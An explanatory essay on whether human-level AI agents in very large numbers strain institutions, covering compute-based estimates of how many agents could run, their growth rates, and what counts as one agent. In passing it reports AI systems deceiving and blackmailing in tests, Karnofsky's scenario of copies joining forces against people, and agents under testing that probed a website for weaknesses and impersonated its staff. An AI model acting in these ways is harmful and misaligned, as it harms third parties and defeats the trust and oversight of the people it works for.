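# Human-level AI agents in very large numbers: what a comparison with one human leaves out

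## Why might an AI agent that is no worse than one human still be a problem in large numbers?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide agency into seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, choosing, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has these capacities to a small degree. Agents that run on large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text) have them to a much greater degree, although for now a person usually supplies the final goal and the agent works out the steps.

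Debates over whether to allow human-level AI agents mostly concern how capable a single agent is and how likely it is to do harm, while the number of agents gets less attention. A human-level agent works about as well as an ordinary competent person, rather than a leading expert, but its owner can start more copies of it almost at once. Showing that one such agent is acceptable therefore doesn't show whether a hundred million of them would be.

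### Why copies come cheap

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, which takes a great deal of time and computing power. The finished model is a file. Running it, called inference, takes far less computing power for each task, so a company can run it many times at once. Each running session, with its own task and memory, is called an instance, or copy. An instance's deployer is the person or organisation that starts it and for whom it acts.

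Crawley and Tanaka (2026) report in *Ecology of AI Agents* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has already run about 10,000 agents at the same time on one mathematical problem. The computers used to train a model can also run it afterwards. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the computers used to train a leading model of around 2027 could run millions of instances of it, which might work on unrelated tasks or all work together.

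A model is trained once, and every instance has that training. Each person takes about two decades to raise and train, and a new accountant needs years of teaching to learn what another already knows.

Human numbers also grow slowly. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections, puts growth for 2026 at 0.83 percent, on a population of 8.30 billion. Estimates differ a little, and FRED's *Population Growth for World*, a World Bank series, gives 0.96 percent for 2024. At 0.83 percent, the population grows by about 69 million a year and would take about 84 years to double. Even at the 1963 peak of 2.3 percent, according to Our World in Data, doubling would have taken 30 years. The new people are also mostly babies, so, migration aside, schools have about five years to prepare for each new pupil, and police have longer before a new person could become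 a suspect. Institutions depend on this notice, which is easy to forget because they have never had to do without it.

### The comparison with one person

The 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* uses a comparison with humans to propose which AI systems to prohibit. It is by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology. Aguirre's criterion covers systems that combine three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it works across a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the things it does best, which for a general system means across a broad range of tasks. Many existing systems have one or two of these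 properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and AlphaFold matches experts at predicting the shapes of proteins but does nothing else.

Aguirre wants to bar systems with all three properties. Under the detailed scheme, a developer could in principle win approval by guaranteeing, among other things, that people can control the system and shut it down. But Aguirre thinks nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable system reliably obedient or well-meaning, so for now the effect would be much the same as a ban.

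Aguirre would set easier terms for agents that are general and autonomous but fall short of experts than for systems with all three properties. The essay's example is a personal assistant that is capable and trustworthy but limited. Its developer would face lighter legal liability, but would still have to register the system, submit it to independent audits and satisfy regulators that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level.

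People are the obvious precedent for allowing human-level AI agents. They are general and autonomous, most of them are not leading experts at anything, and society lives with them. Aguirre considers a bolder version of this argument that also covers expert-level systems, and concedes that there is a case for it, since the world already holds "lots of very smart, agential people" and they are "more-or-less manageable". Judging AI agents by comparing one of them with one human is the per-agent comparison.

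Aguirre argues that AI would not stay at human level, because developers compete with each other, as do their customers, and a human-level system can help build a better one. That may well be right, but it is an argument about capability. Aguirre also proposes limits on computing power, partly to hold general AI at roughly human level. Someone who expects those limits to work can share all of Aguirre's fears about more powerful systems and still wonder what is wrong with agents that remain about as able as people.

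Aguirre's essay discusses copying only briefly. A footnote on the advantages an AI competitor would have over human workers mentions that people could copy it along with any expertise it had acquired. Aguirre also worries about social systems that work only because certain activities are expensive, and wonders what would happen to the courts if filing a lawsuit cost almost nothing. Even if the development of AGI is blocked, Aguirre expects trouble from machines that imitate people on a large scale, such as in scams or public debate. The three-part criterion of autonomy, generality and intelligence leaves all this out, because these are properties of a single system. It gives the same result for one agent as for a billion copies of it.

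### The argument from numbers

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the worry looks like this:

1. Each AI agent is as safe as a comparable human.
2. People can multiply agents quickly and cheaply.
3. Some institutions have capacity for human numbers, growing at human rates, and not for a great deal more.
4. Therefore, showing that each agent is safe does not show that all of them together are safe.

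Comparing one agent with one human is not enough to show whether a billion agents would be a problem. They might still do more good than harm, since they would also do a billion agents' worth of useful work.

A small example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose that people and agents alike commit one serious offence per 10,000 actors a year (an invented rate). A million actors then commit 100 offences a year, and a billion actors commit 100,000. No individual has become any worse. In symbols,

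$$H = rN,$$

where $H$ is the number of offences in a year, $r$ the rate per actor and $N$ the number of actors. The per-agent comparison deals only with $r$. To go from a million actors to a billion and keep the total at 100, $r$ would have to fall to one in ten million. Each agent would then have to behave a thousand times better than the person who served as its standard.

Size alone is not enough to cause a problem, though. At its present growth rate humanity adds a billion people in about fourteen years, and few people expect the courts to collapse as a result. The outcome also depends on whether enforcement capacity grows. Let $K$ be the number of offences that the authorities can detect and punish in a year. They fall behind when the number of offences committed in a year is greater than this, so that $rN > K$. As a human population grows, $K$ tends to grow too, because the new people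 pay taxes and some of them become police officers and judges. If $K$ grows exactly in proportion, so that $K = kN$ for some fixed $k$, then $N$ cancels and the condition is just $r > k$. Only the rate matters in that case, and the per-agent comparison is good enough. If $K$ stays fixed or takes ten years to catch up, the number of agents matters too, and the per-agent comparison is not enough.

$N$ should be the effective population, which is the number of humans and AI agents an institution must deal with, weighted by how much each one does. An agent that files papers day and night may count as several clerks.

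### Where the idea comes from

The economist Robin Hanson worked through much of this decades before there were language models to copy. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that would act just as the originals do. He suspected that copying a brain without understanding it might prove easier than designing an artificial intelligence from scratch. Because uploads would think like humans, the scenario comes close to showing the effect of numbers alone, though Hanson's uploads can also run faster than people.

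Hanson expected economic growth to overtake the fastest rate at which people can have babies, after which the average person would keep getting richer for as long as that growth lasted. Uploads remove that safeguard because a copy needs no upbringing or training. The upload population could grow as fast as factories could make new brains and bodies and somebody would pay for them.

His example is a contract lawyer. Suppose that this upload will agree to a copy whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living, if necessary after repaying a loan for its own hardware. It takes only a few lawyers who think this way. They go on copying until pay in the trade drops close to the least that any one of them will accept, and by then a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of a single person. Nobody in the story does anything wrong. Hanson also noticed that rules written for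 individuals would come under strain. "One man, one vote" might need substantial changes, and it is not obvious which copies a court should punish for the crime of one. (He suggests in a footnote that the law could hold all of them responsible, with fines as the penalty and insurance to spread the cost.)

Hanson still did not want governments to ban copying. He thought a ban would only delay the change and make it more abrupt and unequal when it came. He expected total wealth to rise, so governments could tax uploads if necessary, compensate the people who lost out, and otherwise let uploads live and trade among everyone else. His optimism depends on uploads earning wages and owning property, with part of their wages going to ordinary people who have invested in the firms that lend to uploads. AI agents have no wages or property of their own, and what they earn goes to their deployers.

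Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar case about AI. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, estimated from forecasts that are now old that whoever trained the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year on the same computing power. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he went further and argued that one can make the entire case for extreme concern about AI without assuming it will ever be smarter than a human. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, thought it was a pity that talk of superintelligence had crowded out this argument and that people had hardly made it.

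Karnofsky, however, assumes that the copies have values of their own and may join forces against people. The argument from numbers doesn't need that assumption. Amodei comes closer to this argument when he imagines a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. He says that even if the country only took part peacefully in the world economy, it might cause mass unemployment or radically concentrate wealth. But each genius is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, so it is hard to tell how much of the disruption would come from their number.

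### Where critics part ways

Many people who work on AI safety would not accept that an agent is as safe as a human. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that formally proving an agent's safety is out of reach in practice, and that even a well-aligned agent will eventually fail. Amodei sees ample evidence that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, including deception and blackmail that researchers have observed, and warns that a flaw may stay hidden in tests and small-scale use. These objections add to the worry about large numbers, because a higher $r$ means more harm from the same $N$. The argument grants human-level safety only to see how much of the worry remains.

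A related objection is that multiplying $r$ by $N$, as in the example, gives too low a total because it ignores interactions between agents. According to *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), agents that are individually well aligned can still take part in harmful collective dynamics. Crawley and Tanaka conclude from a mathematical model that safety tests on a small group cannot guarantee the safety of a larger one.

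Copying may not be quick or cheap, because every instance needs chips, electricity and a deployer who thinks it worth the money. Hanson made the same point about uploads, arguing that once copies no longer need upbringing and training, the remaining limits are economic and political. If hardware is scarce, $N$ can grow only as fast as the supply of chips and electricity, though that might still be much faster than 0.83 percent a year.

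The premise about institutions is disputed and has the least evidence behind it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) expects that agents acting independently of individual humans will outnumber people's personal AI assistants, and cautions that methods from small-scale coordination may not work for such a large network of interactions. Those methods are for coordinating software, however, so applying the caution to courts and police requires a further inference.

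In the interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky describes a future that would count against the premise. It resembles the present, where there are many evil people but law-abiding people outnumber them and generally keep them in check. If safe agents likewise outnumber dangerous ones and help to stop them, $K$ grows along with $N$, and copying does not upset the balance. That could happen, but it requires more than good behaviour from the agents. An honest agent that only books flights adds nothing to the capacity of a court or a police force unless someone taxes its deployer or gives some of its copies a different job.

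## How many AI agents could be run, and how fast could the number grow?

The AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the most capable models of 2026, Jason Li estimates in *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of reports from the research group Epoch AI. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model that anyone can download.

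These figures describe what the hardware could support if all of it ran agents around the clock, not how many agents people are expected to start. Li counts each continuously running session as one agent, whether or not a session is comparable to a worker or to a person whom a court might have to deal with.

### From memory chips to working hours

The calculation starts with high-bandwidth memory, which sits right beside an AI chip's processor and feeds it a model's numbers fast enough to keep it busy. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, because its supply currently limits how many AI chips the industry can make. From the memory they work out how many chips the industry could produce. They count these in units of the GB300, a recent chip from the company NVIDIA, so that chips of different makes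 can go into one total. They then multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at once, which depends on the model. If $C$ is the number of chips and $s$ the number of sessions per chip, the number of agents $A$ is

$$A = C \times s.$$

The last step converts agents into workers. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works 40 of them, so an agent that never stops puts in the hours of 4.2 employees. The number of full-time equivalents $W$ is therefore

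$$W = \frac{168}{40}\,A = 4.2\,A.$$

For 33 million agents this comes to about 139 million full-time employees, and for 171 million agents to about 718 million. Li and Bye round the range to 140 to 700 million, while Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper end at 720 million. The 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro would match the working hours of 8 billion full-time employees, nearly the world's entire population. For comparison, Li and Bye note that the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers.

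The estimates at the low end are for the most demanding models. Stewart's estimate for Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's leading models, is 30 to 60 million agents.

In practice, much of the hardware will do other things, such as training new models. When Li and Bye estimate how much revenue the chips could generate, they assume that only 20 percent of the computing power serves paying customers. At that share, 7 million to 34 million frontier agents would be working at any moment, or 380 million agents on the cheaper model. Even the lowest figure is more than three times the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer.

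### How many agents fit on one chip

Most of the uncertainty is in $s$, the number of sessions per chip. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, launched a benchmark called AgentPerf to measure $s$ directly.

The testers first recorded everything that coding agents did while fixing problems in public software projects. They replay these recordings on the hardware they want to test, simulating many agents working at once. A recorded session can last 200 turns, in which the model reasons, edits code and uses tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The software also simulates the pauses while tools run, which typically last about a second. The testers keep doubling the number of simulated agents until the service becomes too slow, then narrow the range to find the largest number that the system can serve at an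 acceptable speed.

NVIDIA reports that each GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three quarters of the requests had to run at a speed of at least 30 tokens (words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes) per second, and 95 percent of them had to start producing output within ten seconds. Each H200, a chip of the previous generation, ran 1.4 agents.

NVIDIA sells both chips, but its engineers tuned only the GB300 system, which Artificial Analysis then ran and verified. Artificial Analysis cautions that the H200 may have more room for improvement. NVIDIA gives the slowest permitted speed as 30 tokens a second, while Artificial Analysis's announcement gives it as 20. At launch, the benchmark searched for the largest number of agents a system could run, but Artificial Analysis's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now describes a test of total output at different speeds. So 57.5 is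 a launch figure, and better software could raise it.

If Li's 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro run at 57.5 per chip, they need about 33 million chips. The same chips would run Li's 33 to 171 million frontier agents at about one to five per chip, so each frontier agent would need roughly 11 to 58 times as much hardware as an agent on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An independent calculation gives a similar number of sessions per chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses hardware specifications to estimate how fast the world's newest NVIDIA chips could produce text, then adjusts the estimate to fit 111 real test runs. It assumes that the chips run Kimi K2.6, another large open model, and that every user gets at least 35 tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input per request, which is typical for a coding agent, the 3.4 million such chips that existed at the end of 2025 could produce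 about 6 billion tokens a second. Dividing by 35 gives at most 170 million sessions, or about 50 per chip, close to the 57.5 that NVIDIA reports for a different model. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would bring it to about 2 billion sessions by the end of 2027. Some of the agreement with Li's 1.9 billion must be luck, because this count covers only one family of chips and treats every request as a fresh one. Still, the agreement makes it seem unlikely that the open-model figure is wrong by a factor of ten.

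In the same work, the number of sessions the chips could run at once falls sharply as sessions get longer. With 8,000 tokens of input, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second, enough for about 570 million sessions at 35 tokens a second each. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce only 500 million tokens a second, enough for about 14 million sessions.

Each new token takes more chip time in a long session because the model keeps a record of everything earlier in the session, and the chip must read that record from memory for every token. An agent that answers a customer's question about a parcel can work with a short record, but one that has spent all day on the same piece of software needs a long one. The number of agents a chip can run therefore depends on the length of their sessions, even for one model at one speed.

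### Why other methods give other numbers

In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI used token counts to estimate how many human workers OpenAI's hardware could match on tasks that AI could already do. It didn't cover other companies.

The researchers estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day. The first estimate was based on computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (an older NVIDIA chip that serves as a standard unit) for running models, enough for about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, its leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate was based on usage. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again from software developers, comes to 20 trillion tokens. Combining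 the two estimates, the researchers settled on a median of 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into a number of human workers is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, which the researchers converted to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives about 80 million workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may be worth less than a token of human thought, so they also used software tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of human work takes GPT-5 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could match only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Pooling the approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

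Uncertainty about the amount of output accounted for a factor of about ten in that interval, and most of the rest came from deciding how much output makes a day's work.

These conversions also help to judge Li's factor of 4.2, which counts only hours. On the 2025 figures, a session that produces 30 tokens a second generates text about 3.6 times as fast as a person thinks. Judged by METR's tasks, it looks much slower, because at that speed GPT-5 would take between 56 minutes and 9 hours to do a person's hour of work. A session that never stopped would therefore do the work of about 0.5 to 4.5 full-time employees, which puts 4.2 near the top of the range. This is only a rough check, because newer models may need fewer tokens for the same work. Li and Bye also say that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies.

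An older approach is to divide the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, it performs about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ a day, so OpenAI's $10^{25}$ operations a day would be enough for about 100,000 brains. Even if each brain counted as three workers because it could work three eight-hour shifts a day, the total would be around 350,000 workers, which is below the bottom of the interval from the token method.

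The gap exists because GPT-5 needs far less computation than this estimate assigns to a brain. To produce tokens at the speed of human thought, it would need about 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than $10^{15}$. The brain figure is also very uncertain, as Epoch AI points out. Using it made sense when no system could do the work, because there was nothing else to measure. Researchers can now count how many agents a chip serves, so they have little reason to base estimates on the brain.

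Other estimates start from the training of a single model. Karnofsky's 2022 estimate of several hundred million copies and Amodei's estimate of millions of instances both use this approach. Its advantage is that it avoids having to forecast the chip market, because it relies only on hardware the developer already has.

Such an estimate shows how many copies could appear soon after training, but it is a poor guide to the total, because other companies have chips too. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that share held through 2027, the three companies could run at most 7 to 50 million of the frontier agents in Li's estimate. Li counts all the world's chips, which assumes that the owners of the rest can also get a suitable model. That's a safe assumption for an open model, but for a closed one it depends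 on whether the developer rents more machines. The worldwide total is more relevant to a court or tax office, which must deal with any agents it encounters, whoever made them.

Country totals of AI computing power are less helpful, because an agent running in a Texan data centre can file a complaint in Belgium as easily as in Texas. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

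Each of these methods requires a choice about which resource to treat as scarce. The brain and token methods mostly count arithmetic. Epoch AI acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 estimate that long sessions depend more on how fast chips can move data in and out of memory. It added that the AI Futures group had tried to model this in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The difference is visible in the results per chip. Seven million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 workers per chip. In AgentPerf's test, an H200, which is an H100 with more memory, ran 1.4 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, worth about 6 full-time equivalents if they never stopped. ChatGPT's traffic in 2025 consisted largely of short conversations, which demand less of the hardware than agents that work for hours.

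### How fast the number could grow

The number of agents can rise because there are more chips or because each chip runs more agents, and recently both have happened. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its raw computing power, which counts only arithmetic operations, rose 2.6-fold. To compare how well chips run agents, Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* uses an index that also covers memory and the links between chips. New chips have improved more at running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests.

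Compound growth at this pace is hard to picture, so a worked example may help. Start with 33 million agents, the low end of Li's estimate, and multiply by 4.6 every year. The time $t$ in years until there are 8 billion, roughly one for each person, follows from

$$33 \text{ million} \times 4.6^{\,t} = 8 \text{ billion}, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 242}{\ln 4.6} \approx 3.6.$$

Because the 33 million includes chips shipped through the end of 2027, the number of agents would reach 8 billion in the second half of 2031. It would reach 1.9 billion, enough to match the working hours of 8 billion full-time employees, about a year earlier.

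Few things grow 4.6-fold a year for long, so this is not a prediction. The table shows how the answer changes with the growth rate.

| Growth per year | What has grown at this rate | Doubling time | From 33 million to 8 billion | From 171 million to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | 5 to 6 months | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 3.4-fold | Supply of tokens from a fixed model, in Epoch AI's projection | 7 months | 4.5 years | 3.1 years |
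| 2.5-fold | Computing power of newly added chips, since 2024 | 9 months | 6.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.49-fold | Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 21 months | 14 years | 10 years |
| 1.0083-fold | Human population, 2026 | 84 years | 660 years | 470 years |

The row for performance per dollar shows a fairly pessimistic case for the industry, in which companies keep replacing and adding chips but hold their spending at today's level. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI (2026). Capacity would eventually grow at about that rate, and the number of agents would still double in less than two years.

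But 4.6-fold growth from 1.9 billion agents would produce 8 billion in under a year. The right starting point depends on how capable an agent has to be. The 1.9 billion figure applies if DeepSeek V4 Pro is good enough for the job.

As prices fall, the same budget can run more agents. Stewart reports a study by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, *The plunging price of thought*, which tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Over the past three years, that cost has fallen by about 47 percent every three months, or about 13-fold a year. The price of DNA sequencing, the usual example of a technology that quickly became cheap, fell a quarter as fast.

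Multiplying this 13-fold drop by the 4.6-fold growth in capacity would count the gains from better chips twice, because they contribute to both. Chips gave 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, so the remaining factor of nearly nine must come from other sources, such as smaller models that match the scores of last year's large ones, better software, or thinner profit margins. Benchmark questions are much shorter than an agent's working day, so it is less clear whether the cost of a day's work by an agent has fallen as steeply.

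Customers normally spend much of such a saving on better models. Someone who could get last year's performance for a thirteenth of the price will often pay the old price for a smarter model. But if agents stay at human level, as in the argument from numbers, there is no smarter model to buy and the savings can go into more copies. A limit on capability that did not also limit hardware could therefore make the number of agents grow faster. An agent as good as today's frontier models now needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware as one running on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If hardware needs fell as fast as prices, an agent that good would, in 11 to 19 months, need no more hardware than the DeepSeek agent needs now.

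Some companies' computing power has grown faster than the industry's as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, about a 17-fold increase in two years. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

### What could slow it down

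Epoch AI does not expect capacity to keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Part of the recent growth came from the switch to a new generation of chips, and such improvements arrive in bursts. Performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, came to make up most new spending. Once most of the world's AI chips are Blackwell chips, that switch cannot be repeated. NVIDIA says its next platform, Vera Rubin, will bring further gains, but it would have to match Blackwell's very large jump to sustain the same growth rate.

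Growth in chip production has already slowed. The computing power that the industry adds each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Bogaart and colleagues. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Memory is the tightest constraint on chip production. Epoch AI found that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, and a similar share of the specialised packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Because AI companies already use nearly all of the supply, they can't get much more by outbidding other industries, and further growth requires new factories.

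Electricity is another limit. In NVIDIA's results, one megawatt was enough for 61,400 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so 1.9 billion of them would need about 31 gigawatts. That covers only the AI chips and their memory, not cooling, networks or ordinary processors. OpenAI's whole fleet ran on about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the use of 1.5 million average American homes. At that rate, 31 gigawatts is enough for about 24 million homes. If frontier models draw similar power, one agent at the low end of Li's range would occupy a whole chip and use about three quarters as much electricity as a household. That electricity would cost little compared with a salary, but tens of millions of such agents would add a large load to a power grid.

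Li and Bye warn that data centre construction could delay when the hardware starts work, so some chips that ship in 2027 may not run anything until later. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta plans a data centre more than twice as large, which Epoch AI expects to reach that size by January 2028.

Demand may matter more than any of this, and Epoch AI's publications reach different conclusions about it. In May 2026 its researchers found that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold. They expected a shortage, with higher prices for the largest models and everyday users moving to smaller ones. They acknowledged that the evidence was poor, since nobody outside the companies knows which models produced the tokens.

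By October, Li and Bye had the opposite worry. If AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. At 2026 prices, the agents that the new chips could run would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion, even if only a fifth of the computing power served customers. So either demand will grow faster, prices will fall, or many of the chips will be underused. The two findings are compatible if people want many more tokens but will not pay today's prices for them.

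With a surplus of chips, far fewer agents would be running than the hardware allows, but a sudden increase would also be easier. Normally, a large increase in the number of agents takes years of building factories and other facilities and connecting them to power, all of which outsiders can watch. If millions of chips are already installed and underused, a new model or a new use for an old one could bring them into full use within days.

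## What counts as one agent, and is a copy equal to a person?

Huawei expects as many as 900 billion AI agents to be at work by 2035, about 100 for every person, according to a Thai news report, posttoday's *Huawei คาด AI Agents จะมากกว่าประชากรมนุษย์ 100 เท่าในปี 2035* (2026). Li's highest estimate for the chips shipped through 2027 is 1.9 billion agents, about 470 times fewer. The different years could explain the whole gap, because the number would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035, and capacity to run agents has lately grown faster than that.

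The two figures may also measure different things. Li counts sessions that run continuously, while many agents would be idle for most of the day. If each of Huawei's 900 billion agents ran for three minutes a day, spread evenly around the clock, together they would need about 1.9 billion continuous sessions. The chips shipped through 2027 could then run them all without any growth.

Huawei also predicts that the world will use 100,000 times as many tokens a year by 2035, according to TechNode's *Huawei predicts global annual token consumption will rise 100,000-fold by 2035* (2026). Counting tokens measures activity without defining where one agent ends and the next begins. That suits a company planning data centres, but a court deals with parties and cases, so someone still has to work out how many of each would result from that activity.

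### Five counts of one firm

"A billion agents" can mean a billion registered accounts, running sessions, full-time equivalents, distinct models or deployers. A bookkeeping firm, for example, might run 10,000 sessions of one model, day and night, for 200 customers. Each customer's 50 sessions would share one account to log in to banks and tax offices.

| Unit | The firm's total | Question it suits |
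|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 200 | How should a website limit logins or requests? |
| Running sessions | 10,000 | How much hardware do the agents need, and how much can they do at once? |
| Full-time equivalents | 42,000 | How do the agents compare with a workforce? |
| Distinct models | 1 | How many agents could share a flaw? |
| Deployers | 1, or 200 if the customers count | Who is responsible? |

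The number of accounts is the easiest to manipulate. The firm could register a separate account for every session, or put everything through one login, without changing any of the work. The figure of 42,000 full-time equivalents includes a factor of 4.2 because the agents never stop, and it would be 10,000 if the firm ran them only in office hours. The number of deployers has two answers because a deployer normally both starts an agent and benefits from its work, but here the firm starts the agents and its customers benefit.

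The effective population depends on the institution, so none of these counts is automatically the right one. Suppose each customer still files one tax return a year, as it did when people kept its books. The office that receives the returns deals with 200 taxpayers, as before, however many sessions added up the figures. But if the agents also lodge 50 objections for each customer, where a typical customer used to lodge one, the office that handles objections has the workload of 10,000 ordinary customers. For an accountant looking for a job, the relevant number might be as high as 42,000.

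### Are agents only tools?

Someone could accept all these numbers and still deny that agents add to the population in any sense that matters. On this view, the bookkeeping firm is one company, however many sessions it runs. The sessions have no ambitions or debts of their own, and they run because the firm started them to do its customers' books. They are no more members of the public than a bank's automatic payments are. A world with a billion agents would have the same people and firms as before, each able to do more, as they could after getting telephones and computers. Societies already have laws about what people may do with powerful tools.

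This is the most serious objection to the argument from numbers, but it changes less than it seems to. Let $D$ be the number of deployers and $m$ the average number of agents that each one runs, so that there are $Dm$ agents. If agents commit offences at the rate $r$, the total is

$$H = rDm.$$

If agents don't count as actors, we can attribute their offences to deployers instead, at $rm$ offences per deployer. The total stays the same. If a deployer runs a thousand agents, each as law-abiding as a person, the police still have to deal with as many offences as a thousand people would commit.

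The objection matters more for $K$, the number of offences that authorities can detect and punish. One court order against the bookkeeping firm could stop 10,000 sessions, whereas stopping 10,000 people takes much more work. Deployers also have money and reputations to lose, so the threat of punishment can influence them. Policing a million agents may be easier than policing a million people if ten well-known firms run all the agents, but not if a million anonymous deployers run one each.

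The objection also assumes that the deployer decides what the agent does, but often the deployer has chosen only the goal. A traveller who asks an agent to get a refund for a cancelled flight hasn't chosen between a polite email, a complaint to a regulator and a lawsuit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills gaps in its instructions and goes ahead on its own assumptions if the user doesn't reply, though it waits for an answer before consequential decisions. That is sensible design, but the agent still has to judge which decisions are consequential.

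An agent's choices can also affect people other than those who set its task. In three incidents in October 2026, agents that another company was testing for safety probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. They reached no private data. A decent employee would not have behaved like that, so the incidents show how far an agent's actions can reach but fall outside the assumption that agents are as safe as people.

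Close supervision would make agents more like tools, and most current users seem to supervise closely. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and counted each session as one agent. It found that 84 percent of users never ran more than two sessions at once. Even people who sometimes ran more spent over 80 percent of their active time with a single agent. But the 4.7 percent of users who ran four or more at once relied much more on unattended work, with a median of 47.5 percent on Jellyfish's measure of autonomy, compared with zero for people who ran one at a time. The data leave out any helper agents that a session starts by itself, so the number of agents per person is probably higher.

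In an eight-hour day, a manager at the bookkeeping firm could give each of the 10,000 sessions just under three seconds. Employers can't watch thousands of staff either, so they tell them roughly what to do and rely on their judgement. Everyone still accepts that the staff are actors. An agent with similar discretion has a similar effect on the outside world, even if only its deployer can be sued or fined.

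Some agents replace a person who would have done the same work. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults, which Epoch AI reported in August 2026, one in five said AI now does tasks they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. If an agent sends the ten letters that a contractor would have sent, the recipients notice no difference. The effective population grows when agents are so cheap that deployers ask for things they would never have paid a person to do.

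### What is the individual?

Counting sessions assumes that each session is an agent. The agent could instead be the chip, or the model, in which case the bookkeeping firm has only one agent. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects both alternatives in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that people talk to "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, this means that their behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with beliefs and desires, whether or not there is a mind behind it. Each quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to a thread of memory, such as one continuing conversation.

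A chip is a poor candidate for what counts as one agent, because it can serve dozens of unrelated sessions, and a single conversation can move between machines without the user noticing. Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, whose characters have one set of memories at work and another at home. If memory is what makes an individual, one chip can house many individuals, just as one body in the series houses two.

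Chalmers's answer comes close to counting sessions, but threads are harder to count than people. A user can pause a thread for a month and then resume it. A developer can copy a thread halfway through, which leaves two agents that share a past but diverge from then on. If the 50 sessions that serve one bookkeeping customer all read and write a shared memory, it isn't obvious whether they are 50 individuals or one.

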